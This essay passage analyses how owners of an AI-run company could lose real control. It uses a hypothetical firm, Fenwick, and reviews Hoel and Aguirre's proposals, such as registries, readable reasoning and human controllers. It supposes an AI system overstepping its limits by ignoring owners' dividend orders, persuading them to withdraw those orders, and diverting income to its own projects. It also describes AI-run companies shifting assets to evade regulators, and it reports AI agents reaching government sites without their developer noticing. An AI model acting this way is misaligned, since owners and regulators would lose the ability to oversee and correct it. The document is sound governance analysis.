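The loss of dividends alone does not make the siblings' title bare. Many growing companies pay no dividends for years, but their owners can still benefit by selling their shares at a higher price. An accountant might value Fenwick at £80 million, but a buyer would pay that only if they expected to get money out of the company one day, and they would face the same AI system.

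The siblings can also close the company. British law requires 75% of the votes for this, so all three would have to agree. Suppose the warehouses and equipment would sell for £45 million, Fenwick owes its lenders £22 million, and breaking its contracts with the supermarkets would cost £14 million. That leaves £9 million, or £3 million for each sibling. This is much less than a third of £80 million, but because they can collect it, they have more than bare title.

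If the cost of breaking the contracts rose to £23 million, closing the company would leave the owners with nothing. With no dividends, no realistic buyer and no other way to run the business, they would in practice hold only bare title. They would still have every legal right they had at the start, including the right to order a dividend.

The siblings can easily test their position by using that right. If they order a dividend of £1 million and the AI system pays it, they still have both benefit and control, even if they have not used their power for years. The result is less clear if the system persuades them to withdraw the order. It might have good reasons, as a loyal adviser sometimes does, but the siblings can no longer judge them. If the system ignores the order, they would have to turn to their bank and the courts, and the value of their title would depend on how much they could recover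 that way.

Even then, the AI system would not own anything. It would control the assets and could spend the income on its own projects, but it would have no right that a court would enforce. The owner, or member, of a Delaware AI company would have powers similar to the siblings', since the draft law lets the member order distributions and dissolve the company. Those powers could become just as impractical to use.

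| Question | Owners decide on advice | Owners approve everything | Removal is impractical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose name is on the record? | The siblings' | The siblings' | The siblings' |
| Who gives binding instructions? | The siblings | The siblings in law; in practice the AI system decides and they sign | The siblings in law; the AI system in practice, unless they can still make it obey |
| Who takes the income and the capital? | The siblings receive £200,000 each a year | The siblings receive £300,000 each a year | The siblings have the right to both, but the AI system's projects use up the income |
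| Who can enforce the arrangement or replace the title holder? | The siblings can cancel the AI system in a month | The siblings can replace it in two months for £400,000 | The siblings can close the company, but may receive little or nothing |
| Who answers for the debts? | Fenwick, and the siblings for any breach of their duties as directors | The same, with a greater risk of such a breach | The same, although the siblings may get nothing in return |

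The last row gives the siblings a reason to act early. If their situation comes to match the right-hand column, they could carry a director's legal risks without a director's power or an owner's income. When B holds a flat for C, B can at least ask C for repayment.

The proposal in *How to Count AIs* would deliberately create many companies like Fenwick. These A-corps would have human owners, but the A-corps themselves would own the resources that AI systems need to accomplish their goals. Whether the human owners kept the benefit would depend largely on who decided how much profit to pay out.

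### Hoel and Aguirre's proposals

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) proposes rules to prevent humans from losing control in this way. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Much of the paper argues that current AI systems lack the kind of consciousness that would justify human-like rights. The part relevant to ownership is about companies run by AI systems, which Hoel and Aguirre call machine corporations.

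Companies already have many of the rights of a person. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, points out that an AI system running a company would in effect acquire all of these rights, including the right to spend money on American elections. The AI system would not need a legislature to grant it these rights.

Hoel and Aguirre also worry that thousands of machine corporations could register in the Marshall Islands and trade in the United States or Europe, a scenario Markovic (2026) describes in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. When a regulator pursued one of them, the group would move that company's assets to sister companies and form a new company to replace it. Like Harari, Hoel and Aguirre worry that the threat of prison would not restrain such companies.

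They mainly recommend that a company be allowed to form or do business in a jurisdiction only if a human whom the authorities can identify really controls it and answers for its actions. They also propose a national registry that would give each AI agent an identifier, like a car's number plate, linking it to a human supervisor. They would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. According to Markovic, they suggest that new international standards against money laundering could cut non-compliant companies off from banks.

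Registration would help most when nobody knows who is behind an AI agent, as with the one that hired Sam. It would not have to make every owner's name public. AI Frontiers describes a design in which a third-party registry links each agent to a responsible legal person, while the businesses the agent deals with see only a pseudonym. But a registry would help little with Fenwick, whose owners and AI system are already known to everyone involved.

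Readable decisions would be more useful there. If the siblings suspected that the system was spending money on its own projects, they or a court could look at why it had chosen them. A machine corporation's reasoning might fill millions or even billions of documents, so the siblings would need another AI system to search them. A readable explanation helps only if it describes how the system really reached its decision.

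A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm on its own. The law gives people a reason to supervise their AI systems, but does not make them able to do so.

Governments could also step in where owners cannot. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) distinguishes humans, whose basic rights the state recognises, from companies, which the state creates and can therefore dissolve. A court could close Fenwick even if the siblings had become too dependent on its AI system to try. But a government can become dependent on an AI system too. If Fenwick stored a tenth of the country's frozen food, officials might hesitate to close it.

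### Whether the human controller could become a nominee

A rule that requires a human controller could fail if companies hire someone to fill the role, as they hired Leticia Montoya and might hire Diego. Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. They also don't know how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another.

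A ban on paid nominees would not affect the siblings at Fenwick, who really own the company, want to control it and would pass any identity check. They became nominal controllers because the AI system made more decisions than they could examine, and because its decisions were usually better than theirs.

*From Slaves to Synths* (2026) makes the traditional argument that a company's decisions can be traced to human agents and shareholders. An investigator could trace every decision at Fenwick to a sibling's approval. But the approval would not show why the company made the decision, and the sibling might not remember approving it.

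The evidence on human supervision is discouraging. Studies of pilots, doctors and other professionals have long found automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer despite signs that it is wrong. AI developers can also miss serious misconduct by their systems. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to websites run by the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which acknowledged this in September, had not noticed. One incident cannot show how often supervision fails, but OpenAI has far more expertise and better access to its agents than the owners of a cold storage business would.

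A law could therefore test control by what the controller can do, rather than by who signs. For example, it could require a company to switch off its main AI system for three days each year and run on a rival system or human staff. Fenwick would pass easily in its first year. In its fifth it might have to pay a rival supplier to stand by, which would keep a replacement available, but by its twelfth it would fail.

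Such a test would be expensive, and some companies would lose business to competitors in countries without one. But it would catch the problem early. A company that first struggled to pass in its seventh or eighth year would probably still be paying dividends, and its owners could still afford to change the system.
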